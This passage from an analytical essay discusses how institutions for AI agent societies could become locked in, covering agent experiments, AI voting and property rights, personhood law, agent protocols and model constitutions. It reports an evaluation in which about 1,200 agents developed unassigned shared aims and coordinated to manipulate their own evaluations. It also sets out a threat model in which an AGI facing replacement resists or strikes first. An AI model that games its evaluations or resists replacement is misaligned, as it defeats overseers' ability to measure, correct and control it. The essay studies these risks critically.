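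Agents traded a vote for access to a puzzle three times in the worlds where the allocator had real power, and never in the worlds where the allocator was a figurehead. This resembles the first step in Pierson's account of how power sustains itself, in which people in authority use their power to win the next contest. To test whether the later steps follow, researchers could give allocators real power for ten days, then assign puzzles at random and see whether the early winners stay richer or keep winning elections.

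Zhang and Shang removed one reason for competing, though not partway through a world. In four further worlds, energy was only a number on the screen, and agents could not die for lack of it. Energy transfers fell from 41 in the comparison worlds to one, and agents stopped supporting others whose balances were low. But elections were still contested. Agents promised access to puzzles 36 times, and the longest exclusions lasted almost four days longer on average.

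The agents in these four worlds had never lived with the threat of death, so their competition for office was not a political habit left over from scarcity. The four worlds show that such competition can arise without that threat. The test for lock-in is whether the competition would persist among agents that had begun with the threat and later lost it.

Agents do not always organise themselves. In a trial world with elections, charges and a way to transfer energy, but no puzzles to solve, Zhang and Shang recorded 76 public messages and no transfers. There was only one such world, so it is hard to know how typical this was, but the result is evidence against the idea that agents will form economic relations whenever they have the means.

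### Rules that suit one model and fail another

The harm from keeping an early rule depends on how badly the rule could fit later conditions. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) provide some evidence on this in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*. They turned seven historical institutions into ways of organising a team of agents and compared them with a single agent. In their version of Tang China's government, for example, one agent drafts a plan, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six ministries carry it out. Their version of Edo Japan divides the work between domains that act in parallel, and their version of the Mongol Empire is a chain of specialists.

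They tried each arrangement with three models on 23 fairly short tasks, such as drafting emails and managing files. These were some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |

Each model did best under a different institution. MiniMax did best under the Tang arrangement, where the reviewer caught its mistakes. With Kimi, the reviewer sometimes rejected a plan 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the Kimi team used all 32 of its allowed steps without getting a plan approved, so it never carried one out.

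Fei and colleagues report gaps of 57 to 61 points between the best and worst arrangements for each model. For MiniMax, the worst arrangement was the single agent, which isn't really an institution, and the gap among the seven institutions was about 45 points. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points and the rankings changed again. Each combination of model, institution and task set was run in full only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

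Suppose a society had adopted the Tang arrangement because it worked well with MiniMax, and its members' owners then switched to Gemini. Its score would fall from 88 to 27 per cent, less than half of what a single Gemini agent achieved. The Edo arrangement would have scored slightly lower with MiniMax but far higher with Gemini. A founder who tested only MiniMax could not have known this.

The experiment does not show that such a society would be stuck with the Tang arrangement. The teams worked through separate tasks and had no say over how they were organised, and Fei and his colleagues note that the institutions were static. An owner who saw the score collapse could reorganise the team in minutes. Reorganising could take much longer if other agents' contracts and software had come to depend on the reviewer's approval.

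### Observations outside the laboratory

Moltbook has lasted longer than any of these experiments, so its agents' habits have had months to settle. Its ten busiest accounts have become more dominant, which could be a case of increasing returns, where agents reply to prominent accounts and so make them more prominent. But posting would be just as concentrated if most owners had lost interest and switched their agents off while a few kept theirs posting around the clock.

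Researchers have no second Moltbook, started with different rules, to help them decide between these explanations. If the software that selects posts for agents puts popular ones first, agents may also copy a style of posting only because they keep seeing it, and the apparent norm could vanish as soon as someone changed the ranking. Human instructions could also produce an apparent norm, since an agent whose owner tells it to write about security every day has a regular habit that it did not learn from other agents. Only a small minority of accounts have a verified link to an owner, so researchers will often be unable to find out who chose a behaviour.

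The clearest case of agents forming conventions that nobody wanted is still OpenAI's July 2026 security evaluation. Törnberg, citing an August report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. They also developed shared aims beyond their assigned tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

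This population was much larger than those in the experiments, and its agents were far more capable than players of a naming game. It is strong evidence that conventions can spread among agents without a designer, but much weaker evidence about how long they would last. There was no matched population that had started with different conventions, and nobody changed the agents' tasks to see whether habits suited to the old tasks would persist.

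Researchers could investigate part of this by starting fresh copies of the same agents several times in a secure setting with a shared message board. If the copies formed much the same conventions every time, the conventions would be a predictable product of the model and the task, and preventing them might require new training. If each group formed different conventions, early accidents would matter more, and the first few agents' messages could shape what a thousand others did. In either case, a single agent would find the conventions hard to change, but the company running the evaluation could easily end them by stopping all the agents and erasing the board.

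## Arrangements that would be hardest to undo

A company can end its agents' conventions by erasing their message board, but only while it owns the board and nobody else would be worse off. Change becomes harder when somebody benefits from a rule, when other people's software relies on it, or when somebody has gained the power to block changes. Reformers can sometimes pay the beneficiaries to give up a rule, and they can often build a translator between an old standard and a new one. They have no similar remedy against people who control the procedure for changing the rules, so arrangements that hand out that control are probably the hardest to undo. Votes for AI systems would be especially hard to undo, because a vote gives its holder both a benefit to defend and a share of that control.

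### Votes for members that can be copied

Democracies usually have years to adjust to a growing electorate, since a new citizen takes about eighteen years to reach voting age, but a digital mind could be ready to vote as soon as someone copied it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that if digital minds became a large enough majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

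Suppose a country of 1,000,000 human voters gives the vote to 1,000 AI systems, and the number of AI voters then doubles every month. Repealing their right to vote requires two thirds of all votes. Everybody votes, with all the humans for repeal and all the AI voters against it.

After *n* months there are 1,000 × 2ⁿ AI voters. They can block repeal once they number over 500,000, which is more than a third of the electorate. They have a majority above 1,000,000 and two thirds of the votes at 2,000,000. Each threshold is double the one before, so a population that doubles every month passes one a month.

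| Month | AI voters | Share of electorate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256,000 | 20.4% | Humans can still repeal |
| 9 | 512,000 | 33.9% | AI voters can block repeal |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 50.6% | AI voters have a majority |
| 11 | 2,048,000 | 67.2% | AI voters can amend alone |

The humans' last chance at repeal comes in month 8, when AI voters make up a fifth of the electorate and are still too few to have outvoted the humans on anything. If repeal takes six months to pass through parliament, its supporters have to start in month 2, when few people would think it urgent because there are only 4,000 AI voters, or 0.4 per cent of the electorate.

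The result depends on the assumption that each group votes as a bloc. In month 9 the humans are only 8,000 votes short of two thirds, so repeal would pass with the support of fewer than 2 per cent of the AI voters. A month later it would need about a third of them. AI voters from many developers might well disagree that much, but copies of one system probably would not. The result also depends on how fast the AI population grows. If it doubled every ten years, the country would have more than eighty years to pass a repeal.

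Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of a duplicate might have to share their own vote with it. In the example, each original AI voter and all its copies would then have one vote between them, and the AI share of the vote would stay at about 0.1 per cent. They test whether such a rule is fair by asking if people would accept it for themselves. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would presumably stop the richest candidates from winning elections with clones.

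That is a good test of fairness, but the rule also needs to define a copy. A company could alter each new mind slightly and call it an original. If it designed minds from scratch, it would have no vote of its own to share with them. These questions should be settled before the minds concerned can vote on them.

The same growth would strain a welfare system. A fund that pays out $1 billion a month could give every voter about $1,000 at the start of the example, but only $328 by month 11. Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to be much cheaper to support than humans, so an equal payment could be too small for a human to survive on but still enough for a digital mind. The digital minds, by then the majority, would have no self-interested reason to change the system.

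One solution they consider is to create a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to protect human property and privileges, which would deliberately give the arrangement its own defenders. They ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind to consent, and note that people who happily teach children to respect their elders might object to instilling that respect by editing genes. There is also a practical danger that, if the founders got the terms wrong, minds designed to uphold them would defend the mistakes too.

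### Property, contracts and the reasons for them

AI systems could have some legal rights without being able to vote. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue, mainly for the sake of human safety, that AGI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can.

They argue that an AGI would by default be the property of the company that made it. If the system shared only 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent. The system would expect this and have reason to resist, so the company would have reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by striking first even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it when it already expects to be shut down, and humans cannot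 credibly promise to leave it running.

Both sides gain from trade and would lose all future exchanges by fighting, so war becomes less attractive as trade creates more wealth. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the losses from war with a contest that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

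This argument holds only if the rights are hard to withdraw. An AGI that expected to lose its property next year would have little reason to build good relations now. Once AGIs had traded for a while, they and their human customers would have wealth to protect. A hospital that bought its drug designs from an AGI might oppose repeal as strongly as the AGI did.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Courts would keep recognising an AGI's contracts and property only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous, for example by buying weapons or political influence, or by improving its own capabilities without human oversight. This would let a court punish one offender without anyone repealing the rights of all the others. However, the court would have to catch the offender before it became too powerful to punish.

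The reason for the rights could also disappear. Trade keeps the peace only if humans have something to offer, and the argument that they will is based on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AGI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might do better to let them starve.

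If a different resource became scarce, the case for the rights could therefore disappear while their holders remained rich. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AGI might use its rights to grow so powerful that it no longer gained from peace. They still think that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, because their model predicts conflict without rights. That conclusion depends on the prediction being correct. If people could safely control such systems for decades, they would gain much less by granting rights early, and the rights would be just as hard to take back.

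*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger right. Each AI would own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. This ownership would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. Governments often end costly privileges by buying them out, but they could not do so here because the AIs would be unable to sell. The proposal leaves open how to count AIs that can be copied. If every copy counted separately, the 2,048,000 AI voters of month 11 would each have a permanent claim to hardware.

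### Granting a status and recognising one

The legal form of a right can determine how easily a state can later take it back. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes corporate persons from natural persons, such as human beings. A state creates corporations and may dissolve them, but it only recognises natural persons, who already exist, and may not revoke their fundamental rights.

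Corporate status for an AI would be legally easier to reverse than recognition as a natural person, though a rich AI corporation might have enough lobbyists and customers to make dissolving it politically impossible. Some people want AI systems recognised as natural persons precisely because that would be hard to reverse. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that such recognition would give some future systems a way to establish rights that no state may suspend, including a right to continued existence and freedom from slavery. If a state recognised a system by mistake, those rights would also make the mistake hard to correct.

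Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have worried that AI rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that an off-switch, unlike a kill-switch, preserves a system's weights and current state so that someone can restart it later. American law already lets the authorities restrict people's liberty for public safety through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention. It could permit suspending an AI person in the same way, subject to regular review.

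This is a persuasive answer to the worry about one dangerous system, but it does less to make personhood reversible, because a suspended system would still be a person and would presumably still own its property. Alexander and Simon do not think present language models qualify as natural persons, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

### Laws that deny AI any status

Legislators could also make the opposite mistake, by fixing in law that no AI system can ever be a person. Several American states have already passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for AI, nonhuman animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient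 and barring them from owning property or marrying.

These are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature could repeal by an ordinary vote. Repeal would be hard because the owners of AI systems could lose a great deal if those systems could keep their earnings or refuse work, and the systems themselves could not sue, vote or give money to a campaign. Owners' interests can be expensive to overcome. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. The comparison is only with the power of the owners, because nobody knows whether any AI system has interests.

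Owners could also choose members who would never complain. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if the market rewards compliance, one unusually compliant mind might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Each member might sincerely consent to its treatment. A legislature that waited for AI systems to object before reconsidering their status might therefore never reconsider it.

There is also good reason for caution about AI personhood, since a company might try to escape responsibility by blaming an AI that owned nothing and could not pay damages. California has addressed this problem without settling whether an AI is a person. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI have been unable to defend themselves in court there by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously.

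If digital minds have interests, repeal might come too late for many of them. Shulman and Bostrom expect obsolete minds to be erased under economic pressure so that newer ones can run on the same hardware, which could mean vast numbers of very short lives. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the cost of running them. A future legislature could then revive or compensate minds that an earlier one had wrongly treated as tools. Storage would not make up for past suffering, but it costs little and does not commit anyone to giving AI systems votes or property.

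### Standards that other software relies on

A technical standard can last even if nobody likes it, because each program that uses it makes it more useful to the next. Agents that have not dealt with each other before need standards for at least proving who they are, finding one another, using tools and making payments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how agents use tools. An agent's software requests a list of tools from a server. The list specifies the information each tool needs, and the software sends its requests in that format. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find and communicate with each other. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to connect to it. Ruan reports that A2A had more than 50 partners when Google released it in April 2025.

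The payment protocol x402 is named after a web error code, "402 Payment Required", that websites had hardly ever used. A server that charges for access answers an agent's request with this code and a price, then delivers what was requested once the agent sends a signed payment. Its backers include Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe. Standards for identity are less settled. Ruan describes one candidate, the Agent Network Protocol, which uses decentralised identifiers, names that an agent can prove it controls without relying on a central registry.

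The companies that started the main protocols have been handing them to foundations. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Coinbase and Cloudflare announced a foundation for x402 that September. In December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A foundation makes it harder for one company to close a protocol or turn it against competitors, but it doesn't necessarily give the protocol's users much say. Anthropic announced that MCP's governance would not change after the transfer and that its existing maintainers would keep running the project.

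Ruan looked for institutions that could make wider decisions. He scored the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 functions that a society needs according to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and found that it covered at most 19 per cent. He found much the same pattern in the protocols, whose developers had built technical infrastructure but hardly any institutions to maintain shared values. The percentage is rough because it depends on Parsons's theory and one researcher's yes-or-no judgements. Still, it would not be surprising if competing companies built what they could sell and left the question of who decides until later.

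The protocols still look replaceable. IBM had its own protocol for communication between agents, which its developers merged into A2A in August 2025, before much depended on it. A program can also support two protocols at once, and agents that write software could do much of the conversion.

Identity systems would probably be the hardest to replace. Suppose an agent has five years of customer ratings attached to its identifier. If a better identity system did not recognise that identifier, the agent would lose its ratings by switching. The agent and everyone who relied on its ratings would have a strong reason to stay with the old system. Replacing MCP would be easier because it would mostly mean rewriting connections, and no agent would lose its history.

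The internet's address system has been slow to replace. Under version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has said that he chose this length for what he thought was an experiment. Engineers published the first specification of IPv6, a successor with far more addresses, in December 1995. Seventeen years later, fewer than 1 per cent of Google's users connected over IPv6, and by 2025 the share was still slightly under half.

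The delay had two main causes. A machine that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so early adopters had to keep running both and gained little from the new version. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which relieved the shortage and weakened the case for switching.

Agent protocols should be easier to replace than IPv4, which was built into equipment all over the world. They are mostly software, and their developers can make new versions work alongside old ones. But workarounds could delay the replacement of a bad agent standard, as they did with IPv4. If an identity system had no way to record who was responsible for an agent, companies might each add their own method, and those methods would then have to be replaced too.

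### Who may amend the rules

A rule about who may change the other rules lets the people it favours protect their position. IPv4, by contrast, has no owner who can forbid people to use its successor. The written constitutions that developers give their models already raise the question of who may change the rules.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wrote the document and asked Claude models for comments on it. The company expects to revise it, and gives its own official decision-making processes the final say on safety. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world about how its models should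 behave, and changed parts of the document in response. Neither company gives the public or the models a vote on amendments.

Someone who runs a forum for agents can rewrite its posting rules but can't veto a change Anthropic makes to how all the Claude agents there behave. Agents' owners can switch to another developer's model, which limits Anthropic's power as long as there are good alternatives. Governments could also limit that power by law.

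Consulting the models is a weak check on a constitution, because a model trained on one is likely to approve of it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the document is right for this reason. The problem would grow if a developer let its models help write the next version. Each generation would have learned from the previous version to accept the authority of whoever wrote it, so the models might never propose giving that authority to anyone else.

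*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes enforcing the limits on agents' missions through "immutable smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter. Separate bodies would set the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on NetX's own blockchain. The design also includes a political institution that can update the rules for the whole system after something goes wrong. These updates could change the rules for future missions without altering any existing contract, so how permanent the system would be depends partly on who controls them.

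An enforcer that could judge and act for itself would be harder still to evade. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", a permanent version of the treaty-enforcing AI systems that MacAskill discusses. Two rival states might build one together, but this would fail if either could hide a flaw that the other could not find. Alternatively, if the less skilled state could build a good enough bot, it could design the bot and the more skilled state could inspect it.

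The two states could end an ordinary treaty as soon as they agreed that it was a mistake. If they had built the bot to resist any change to the terms, they would first have to defeat it, having given it the means to defend itself. They could avoid this by building it to accept amendments that both states approved, but it would then have to tell whether approval was genuine, and a government that had seized power by force might claim to speak for its state.

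Bostrom and Shulman are especially wary of early choices that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. If the two states had also designed their citizens to approve of the treaty, as MacAskill's dictator might, those citizens might never amend it, even if they kept the power to do so.

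## The argument for designing institutions early

If votes, property and identity systems for AI agents would be hard to take back, it seems sensible to choose them carefully before many agents have them. The argument for designing an AI society's institutions early has five premises:

1. Arrangements become more costly to change as an AI society grows.
2. If nobody designs the society's institutions, it will settle into a default arrangement.
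3. The default will probably be worse than a designed arrangement.
4. Someone is now able to design a better arrangement and enforce it.
5. The effects of the choice will last.

If all five are true, people should design the institutions before the society is fully grown.

### What each premise contributes

Suppose a well-designed identity system for agents would prevent $3 million more fraud each year than the default, until new technology makes both obsolete in ten years. It costs $5 million to set up, and there is a 50 per cent chance that agents' owners will adopt it. The expected benefit is 0.5 × $3 million × 10, or $15 million, which is $10 million more than the cost.

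If the designed system is no better than the default, the $5 million is wasted. If the chance of adoption is only 10 per cent, the expected benefit falls to $3 million, which doesn't cover the cost either. The conclusion therefore requires that designers can improve on the default and that someone can get their design adopted.

The argument depends much less on the effects lasting. The identity system repays its expected cost in about three years and four months, so someone who doubts that AGI could preserve an institution for millions of years can still accept the argument. Only the broader claim that early design could shape the very long run depends on effects that last that long. If the effects do last, a bad design would also do more harm.

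Rising costs are the reason to design institutions early. If the designers wait three years and the system still costs $5 million, the expected net gain falls from $10 million to $5.5 million because they lose three years of benefits. If the cost has risen to $20 million, the remaining benefits no longer cover it, so the system is no longer worthwhile. These figures exclude the value of anything the designers might learn by waiting. The history of human institutions gives good reason to expect costs to rise where people come to profit from a rule, but less reason elsewhere.

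The argument for designing institutions early could hold even if no default set of rules became settled. Agents would still lose money to fraud if the rules kept changing, though designers who acted late would have less to undo.

### Ruan's case for acting now

Ruan makes the fullest direct case for early design. He argues that institutions last longer if people set them up before social patterns harden, and that OpenClaw's current simplicity is an advantage that shrinks every day.

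Ruan based his 19 per cent score for OpenClaw on a scheme from Parsons, who thought that every viable society must obtain resources (adaptation), pursue common goals (goal attainment), hold its members together and settle their disputes (integration), and preserve its values (latency). In Parsons's theory, values guide the other three functions, much as a thermostat setting controls a furnace while using almost no energy. Ruan concludes that norms should precede markets, because an economy that develops first may make norms harder to introduce.

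Ruan divides each function into four, which gives sixteen institutions, such as courts and quality control. He asks four yes-or-no questions about each: whether it has the infrastructure it needs, whether it operates, whether it coordinates with other institutions, and whether it rests on stated values or principles. For a yes, a mechanism must have a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a documented history of use, and a specific governance purpose, so discussions on Reddit do not count as a legislature.

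OpenClaw scored two out of four for quality control and zero for courts. ClawHub had the infrastructure to check skills, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal was checking them, but the results weren't connected to other institutions and there were no standards for what made a skill good.

OpenClaw scored 12 of 64 possible points, or 19 per cent. Nine of the sixteen institutions had infrastructure and three were operating, but none coordinated with the others or rested on stated values. The four institutions concerned with preserving values earned one point between them. Two raters scored the ecosystem independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ruan warns that this figure may overstate their agreement because most of the answers were no.

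He describes the coverage as "at most 19%", but that is his middle estimate, between 17 per cent under strict scoring and 30 per cent under generous scoring. He also writes that coordination stays at zero even under generous scoring, but two of the seven points that generous scoring adds are for coordination. Neither error changes the general finding that OpenClaw had little formal governance in March 2026. Its governance has since changed a little, or is at least better documented, because ClawHub's policy now lets a banned publisher appeal.

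The low score shows that OpenClaw lacked institutions that Parsons thought necessary, but it doesn't show that OpenClaw's users or agents would be better off with them. Ruan calls his scheme an interpretive aid, not a claim that evidence could prove false, and he accepts that other theories would reveal different gaps. He also acknowledges that he studied only one ecosystem, relied on several papers that weren't peer reviewed, and didn't explain how to protect institutions from agents or owners who try to cheat them.

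Ruan predicts that ecosystems that grow without deliberate design will score below 25 per cent on both goal attainment and values, because markets neglect institutions that earn nobody any revenue. He would count the prediction as confirmed if at least three of four such ecosystems scored that low. That would be good evidence that markets fail to produce these institutions, but someone would still have to compare fraud, disputes or users' losses to find out whether their absence matters.

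Ruan's plan begins with a constitution and rules of membership, then adds monitoring of agents' values, courts and finally economic governance. The constitution therefore comes before the institutions that are supposed to supply its values. Ruan mentions the counter-argument that economic infrastructure determines which institutions are feasible. His budget gives it some support, because some of the money would come from fees on agents' payments, and those payments require a working market. "Norms before markets" is better read as advice about priorities than as a strict sequence.

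Ruan proposes identities recorded on a blockchain, deposits that owners forfeit if their agents misbehave, and rules written as smart contracts. His employer, NetX, has its own blockchain and could gain if people accepted his argument. He may be right, but independent evidence that these tools work better than ordinary registries and contracts would be useful.

### The ICANN comparison

According to Ruan, OpenClaw is at its "ICANN moment". ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, including which endings, such as .com, exist and who runs them. Ruan notes that ICANN dates from 1998, when the internet had about 150 million users.

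The internet was still young when ICANN was founded, but its naming system was already established. Engineers had designed it in 1983, and .com had existed since 1985. One company, Network Solutions, had been the only registrar of .com names for about five years. All these names depended on the root, a single master list of endings such as .com. ICANN's founders could influence who controlled the root, but it was too late to choose a system without one.

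They also had a government behind them. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had long managed the internet's addresses under American government contracts, asked the operators of the root servers to copy the list from his machine instead of Network Solutions'. Eight did, and Postel reversed the change after officials in Washington objected. ICANN took over his role later that year with the backing of the US Department of Commerce. Even so, Network Solutions refused to accept ICANN's authority for about a year. It accepted it in late 1999, in a deal that the department helped negotiate and that let the company keep running .com. Verisign, which bought Network Solutions in 2000, still runs .com.

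Only some of ICANN's founding choices have lasted. It is still a Californian non-profit, and the domain name system still has a single root. But its founders also promised public representation, and its early bylaws reserved nine of the nineteen board seats for directors chosen by ordinary internet users. Users elected five directors in 2000, and ICANN abolished these seats in a reform two years later, within five years of its founding.

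American oversight, which was meant to be temporary, lasted eighteen years. The government had expected to withdraw by the end of September 2000, but its contract with ICANN did not lapse until 1 October 2016. New bylaws then gave a body representing businesses, technical groups, governments and users the power to remove directors and reject budgets. Oversight of the system could still change when the internet had more than twenty times as many users as in 1998, partly because the American government was willing to give up its role.

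Ruan accepts that agent ecosystems have no state behind them, and concludes that this makes early design even more important. The lack of a state may well make good institutions more necessary, but it also makes them less likely to succeed. ICANN has a further advantage, because a name missing from the root is useless to almost everyone, whereas a developer whose skill is banned by ClawHub can publish it somewhere else.

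ICANN's survival also cannot show that early institutions generally last longer than late ones. Showing that would require counting the early institutions that failed and the late ones that endured.

### What the default might look like

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify economies of AI agents by whether they are intentional or emergent, and whether they are sealed off from the human economy or permeable to it. A company's test market with play money is intentional and sealed. If owners let their agents hire one another with ordinary money because it is convenient, the result is emergent and permeable. Tomašev and colleagues think this second kind will arise by accident unless something changes. A completely sealed economy would be useless to people, so the practical choice is how permeable to make it.

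They describe two ways the accidental version could go badly. One is a crash that spreads into the human economy. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, faster than most people could react. Automated trading is widely thought to have contributed. The other is inequality between people whose assistants differ in ability. In early studies, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Agents can negotiate far more often than people, so small advantages could add up.

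Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting crashes by giving agents a separate currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. To limit inequality, every user could receive the same amount of this currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought such an auction is fair if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. They acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more skilfully with the same budget.

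Premise 3 is a comparison, so it needs more than evidence that a default could be bad. In the simulated market described earlier, enforced rules reduced collusion far more than a written prohibition did, so a designed rule can work better than having none. But the team structure that worked best with one model did worse than a single agent with another. The designs people build may also be incomplete. Ruan warns that a half-built system can be worse than none, for example if a society starts expelling members before it has a court to hear their complaints.

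Some defaults may also become fixed while others change. ClawHub dropped its default of not reviewing skills within months. After the campaign of malicious skills, it introduced malware scanning and automatic hiding, and its clean-up left only about a third of the skills published up to March. But its weak rule on identity stayed in place. The attacker lost no money or standing, and could return by opening a new GitHub account and waiting a week.

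### Order without a designer

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can collect all the knowledge people have about their own circumstances, and that market prices convey much of it anyway. On this view, agents and their owners may find better arrangements by trial and error than a committee could design in advance.

Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) describes how cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. They mostly settled the matter by their own norms and paid little attention to liability law. They didn't need a designer because they expected to be neighbours for years and punished bad behaviour with gossip.

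Tomašev and colleagues support design but report some evidence for this view. In one traffic study, a planner with direct control of most vehicles could not find a strategy that both gave individuals a reason to accept it and held up against competition. The best overall result required decentralised competition. They also list criticisms of "mission economies", in which governments steer markets towards a public goal. Planners may oversimplify the goal, favour particular companies, and neglect what people outside government are already doing.

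This objection is serious against a complete blueprint like Ruan's sixteen institutions, but weaker against basic rules that make trial and error possible. The ranchers' norms worked because everyone knew whose cattle had strayed. An agent that can discard its identity after cheating has no reputation to protect, so informal norms do little to restrain it. Persistent identities are therefore a better candidate for early design than, say, detailed rules for dividing up work, which agents can revise among themselves.

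### Designers with interests of their own

People who write early rules may write them for their own benefit. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, delegates from the smaller states insisted on equal votes in the Senate. Virginia then had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming, and every state still has two senators. The bargain may have been necessary to form a union at all, but it puts voters in large states at a greater disadvantage now than it did then.

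Companies that already own much of an AI society's infrastructure are likely to design its institutions. Ruan mentions Meta's purchase of Moltbook and Coinbase's backing for the payment protocol x402, and treats capture by such companies as a central design problem. He adds that whoever defines what counts as a working institution also gains power. Yet he recommends weighting votes on major decisions by how much each voter has staked, while citing evidence that such systems tend to keep power with the rich. *Virtual Agent Economies* comes from a team mostly at Google DeepMind, and Google created the A2A protocol.

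If nobody designs the rules, the same companies' interests would still shape the default through their products. An open design process would at least let others see the choices and object. But a rule that a respected foundation has formally adopted may be harder to challenge than a company's unpopular default, so a design process captured by these companies could be worse than none.

### Who could enforce a design

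Writing a good rule is much easier than getting everyone to follow it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is. Changing it is a collective action problem because everyone might gain from a joint restriction, but nobody gains from adopting it alone.

Suppose ten companies run marketplaces for agents. A speed limit on trading would cost each company $1 million a year in lost business. Each limit would also reduce expected crash losses by $3 million a year, with the savings spread evenly across the ten. A company that acted alone would lose $1 million and save only $300,000. If all ten acted, each would lose $1 million and save $3 million. They would all be better off, but each would do better still if the other nine adopted limits and it did not.

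A government could solve this by making the limit compulsory. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that regulators could revoke agents' credentials, and perhaps make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. Ruan wants regulators and AI safety institutes to supply money and standards. He examined five existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and found that together they at least partly covered fourteen of his sixteen institutions. However, they place duties mostly on states and organisations, and he found nothing that extends those duties to agents operating across many countries. A marketplace might be able to avoid one country's rules by moving to another.

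The need for an authority is in tension with the premise that rules become harder to change over time. An authority strong enough to impose good rules on a young AI society might also be able to correct them later, which would make early design less urgent. For example, about five weeks after the flash crash, American regulators approved automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. The stock market was huge and many people depended on it, but the regulators had legal power over every exchange. Without such an authority, early designers may write rules that nobody follows.

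The case for acting early is therefore strongest when somebody has control now but is likely to lose it. The OpenClaw foundation may lose control of ClawHub this way if rival registries grow. The human voters in the earlier example will certainly lose theirs, because within nine months they can no longer repeal AI voting rights without AI support.

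## When to commit and when to wait

People who still control an AI society may not yet know what rules it needs. In the voting example, humans alone can no longer repeal AI voting rights by the time they see what AI votes can do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. For example, cities already depended on cars by the time scientists understood what exhaust fumes did to their air.

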